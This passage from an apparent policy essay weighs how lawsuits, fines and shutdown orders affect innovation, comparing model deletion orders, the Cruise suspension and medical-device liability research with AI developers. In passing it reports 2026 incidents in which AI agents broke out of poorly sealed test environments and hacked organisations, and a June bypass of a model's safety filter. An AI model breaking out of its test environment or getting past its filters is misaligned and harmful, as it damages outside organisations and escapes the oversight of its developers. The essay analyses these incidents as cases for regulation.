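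California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of testing models without adequate safeguards even though it knew they were dangerous, and of obstructing his investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes Bonta's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

The penalties may be small for a company of OpenAI's size. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each proven violation and that about 700 agents took part in the July attack. If a court counted each agent as one violation, the total would be $1.75 million, though other ways of counting could lead to a far larger sum. The injunction Bonta seeks is probably a bigger threat, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests and trains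 models.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, could also force such changes. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency's October demands ran to more than 50 pages for each company. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how its models are designed.

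As far as is publicly known, none of these steps had taken a model off the market by early December. The government had withdrawn Fable within three days because it feared misuse, yet it left released models on the market after actual break-ins. This difference makes some sense because the models in Anthropic's tests were running without the filters that protect its public products, and Anthropic says those filters would have blocked the attacks. Withdrawing the public products would have done little to prevent another accident in a test. Export controls are also much better suited to concerns about foreign users than to concerns about a company's own laboratory.

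The incidents also show how easily a developer could hide harm. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic told them, and within three months it faced subpoenas. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes officials who insist that reporting "is not optional", but the officials did not explain what would happen to a company that stayed silent. Unless companies face worse consequences for staying silent than for disclosing harm, the next one has a reason to look for it less carefully.

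### Orders to delete a model

American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy AI models, usually because of how the companies obtained the training data. The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, is an early example. The agency alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept their photos after they closed their accounts. The company had to delete those photos and any face-recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures.

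In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete algorithms built on data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, dealt more directly with harm from the system itself. The FTC alleged in 2023 that the chain's face-recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and that staff had followed, searched or accused some of them. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and it could not use face recognition for security for five years.

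These orders did not stop anyone from building better face recognition. Everalbum had already become Paravision, which sells face-recognition software. The company lost an old model but kept its staff and methods, and it said that its latest model used none of the app's photos.

Deleting a large general model would be a much bigger loss. A developer might have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training it, and a single improperly obtained collection of text could affect every later version built on the same base. So far, the largest disputes over training data have had milder outcomes. When Anthropic settled a case in 2025 with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. These cases give developers reason to be careful about where their data comes from, but little reason to fear losing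 a model for being too capable.

### The injury that grounded Cruise

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), is a clearer example of a shutdown after real harm. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a woman crossing the road in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet, trapped underneath.

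California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks later. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise had told officials about the first impact but had not made clear that the car then dragged the woman. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that its staff had tried to show officials the full video but had trouble with the internet connection, and that they did not bring up the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and paid a $500,000 fine.

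The fines were tiny compared with Cruise's other losses. It took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it returned to a few cities, at first with human drivers at the wheel. That December, GM announced that it would stop funding the taxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016.

GM attributed the closure to the time and money needed to expand the business and to growing competition among driverless taxis, not to the injury. The injury could also have contributed, because Cruise lost more than a year while a rival was expanding. But it cannot explain the closure alone. The taxis had lost money before the injury, GM expected to save over $1 billion a year by leaving, and a richer or more patient owner might have carried on.

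The rival was Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. California never suspended Waymo's permits over the Cruise injury. Waymo was giving about 150,000 paid rides a week in October 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and more than 400,000 in February 2026, when it raised $16 billion from investors. Self-driving technology therefore kept improving, and public access to driverless taxis grew several times over after Cruise left the road.

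GM also kept working on the technology. It moved Cruise's engineers to driver-assistance systems for private cars, and in 2025 it announced plans for a car that lets drivers take their eyes off the road on motorways. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company stopped its road tests for nine months. In 2020 it handed its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora, which continued the work.

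These cases suggest that an accident can ruin one company without holding back a whole technology. That depends on a competitor having its own system and a regulator judging each company separately. California judged them separately because every company needed its own permit. If the authorities had banned all driverless cars after the injury, Waymo's rides would have stopped too.

### What liability did to medical devices

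Two or three companies are too few to show what usually happens. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have studied larger numbers of inventions, mostly in medical devices. They mainly compare the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. Suppose patents on one kind of device fall from 100 a year to 80 after a wave of lawsuits, while patents on other devices rise from 100 to 125. If both would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the lawsuits cut patents by 36%, because 80 is 36% below 125.

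Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a sudden rise in liability risk for companies that supplied materials for medical implants. In the 1980s a small company, Vitek, sold jaw implants that contained Teflon, a plastic made by the chemical company DuPont. Many broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had far more money. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants threatened other suppliers at about the same time.

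DuPont won nearly all of its cases, but defending them cost millions of dollars a year, and each jaw implant had contained only a few cents' worth of its plastic. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that patents on implants then fell by about 36% relative to patents on other medical devices. Patents on the polymers did not fall significantly. The suppliers sold most of their plastic to other industries, so they could leave the implant market and keep inventing.

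The damage therefore fell on implant makers, most of which had no connection with Vitek, and on patients who might have used the missing inventions. Congress responded in 1998 with a law protecting suppliers of implant materials from most of these lawsuits.

The same economists found a different pattern among companies that make and sell devices. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024) matched lawsuits against large device makers with the companies' later products and patents. After a lawsuit, companies introduced fewer new products but did not patent less, and their devices became safer. This suggests that they kept inventing but became choosier about what to sell. The evidence is weaker than in the implant study because the same problem, such as an ageing design, may both attract lawsuits and lead a company to launch fewer products.

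An accident can also create demand for inventions. In 2009 a Los Angeles hospital discovered that it had given about 200 patients roughly eight times the intended dose of radiation during CT scans of the brain. Newspapers covered this and similar accidents widely. Galasso and Luo (2021), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, compared radiation-based scanners with other devices before and after the news. Companies patented more ways to reduce radiation risk and brought more new scanners to market. Hospitals still needed scans, and worried patients gave them a reason to buy lower-dose machines.

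*Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), also by Galasso and Luo, tests whether reducing liability discourages invention by studying American states that limited how much patients could win in lawsuits against doctors and hospitals. Patents on medical devices fell on average after these reforms, and fell most in fields where patients were most likely to sue. A doctor who fears a lawsuit will pay for a device that prevents mistakes, and the reforms weakened that motive. Patients may have lost less than the fall in patents suggests, since the number of the most valuable inventions did not seem to change.

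Viscusi and Moore had found signs of the same thing across manufacturing in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), which compared companies facing different liability costs. At the average cost in their sample, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%. At very high costs, liability reduced it. Companies can respond to moderate liability costs by improving the product, but if the costs are high enough, it is cheaper to stop making it.

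### Which developers resemble these companies?

A developer that sells access to its own model is more like a scanner company than like DuPont. It earns money from every use and has a large business to protect, so it has good reason to fix a dangerous product and keep selling it. Anthropic did this in June, when it trained a new filter within three weeks.

A developer that publishes its model's weights for free is closer to DuPont. It may earn almost nothing when someone else builds a medical product on the model, yet an injured patient might sue the developer if the product's maker has no money. The cheapest response would be to forbid medical uses or stop publishing weights. Closed developers could similarly forbid uses in a few risky fields. As with implants, people working in those fields would lose the most, and the developer could continue improving its models for everyone else. But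 the comparison is imperfect because a model's developer can often add a safeguard, whereas DuPont could not make Teflon much safer for jaws by changing a few details of its manufacture.

Developers can also do more to prevent some kinds of harm than others. The break-ins of 2026 happened mainly because companies ran powerful models in poorly sealed test environments. Anthropic now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, check that the environment is sealed before each test, and monitor the model as it works. These measures take time and money but do not make the model less capable. Lawsuits over such accidents should therefore have much the same effect as the fear of radiation did. Developers would spend more on safety but have little reason to build weaker models.

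Misuse of hacking skills is a harder problem, because the same skills help people write and repair software. If governments or courts punished AI developers for every misuse, some developers might have to choose between a weaker model and a filter that blocks much legitimate work. Anthropic chose the filter, but a smaller company that could not build a good one might choose the weaker model or leave the market.

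Developers can also respond better if they know what will lead to a shutdown. Scanner makers knew that a lower dose was safer and could measure it, but nobody has an equally simple measure for a model. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating ways around a model's filters. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work an attacker has to do, and how easily people can find it. The June bypass would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. If governments adopted such a scale, a developer could estimate before a release whether a flaw was likely to get the product shut down. But the companies writing the scale would also be subject to it, so a government would need to check that the thresholds were strict enough.

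Patents, the main measure in the device studies, are also a poor guide to progress in AI. Patents count inventions, and a field can produce fewer of them while its best products improve quickly. AI developers keep many of their methods secret, so a fall in their patents might be weak evidence of slower progress. The more useful finding for AI is that companies moved their effort towards safety when customers or courts rewarded it, and away from a product when they could not control the risk or earn enough to justify it.

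All of these harms were also small compared with the catastrophes that worry some AI researchers. Waymo could replace Cruise because California stopped only one company, and Fable's customers could switch to other models for 19 days. After a disaster that killed thousands of people, governments might stop every developer, including those whose systems had caused no harm. No rival could then replace the developer responsible, and progress in general capability would depend on how long the ban lasted and how many countries enforced it.
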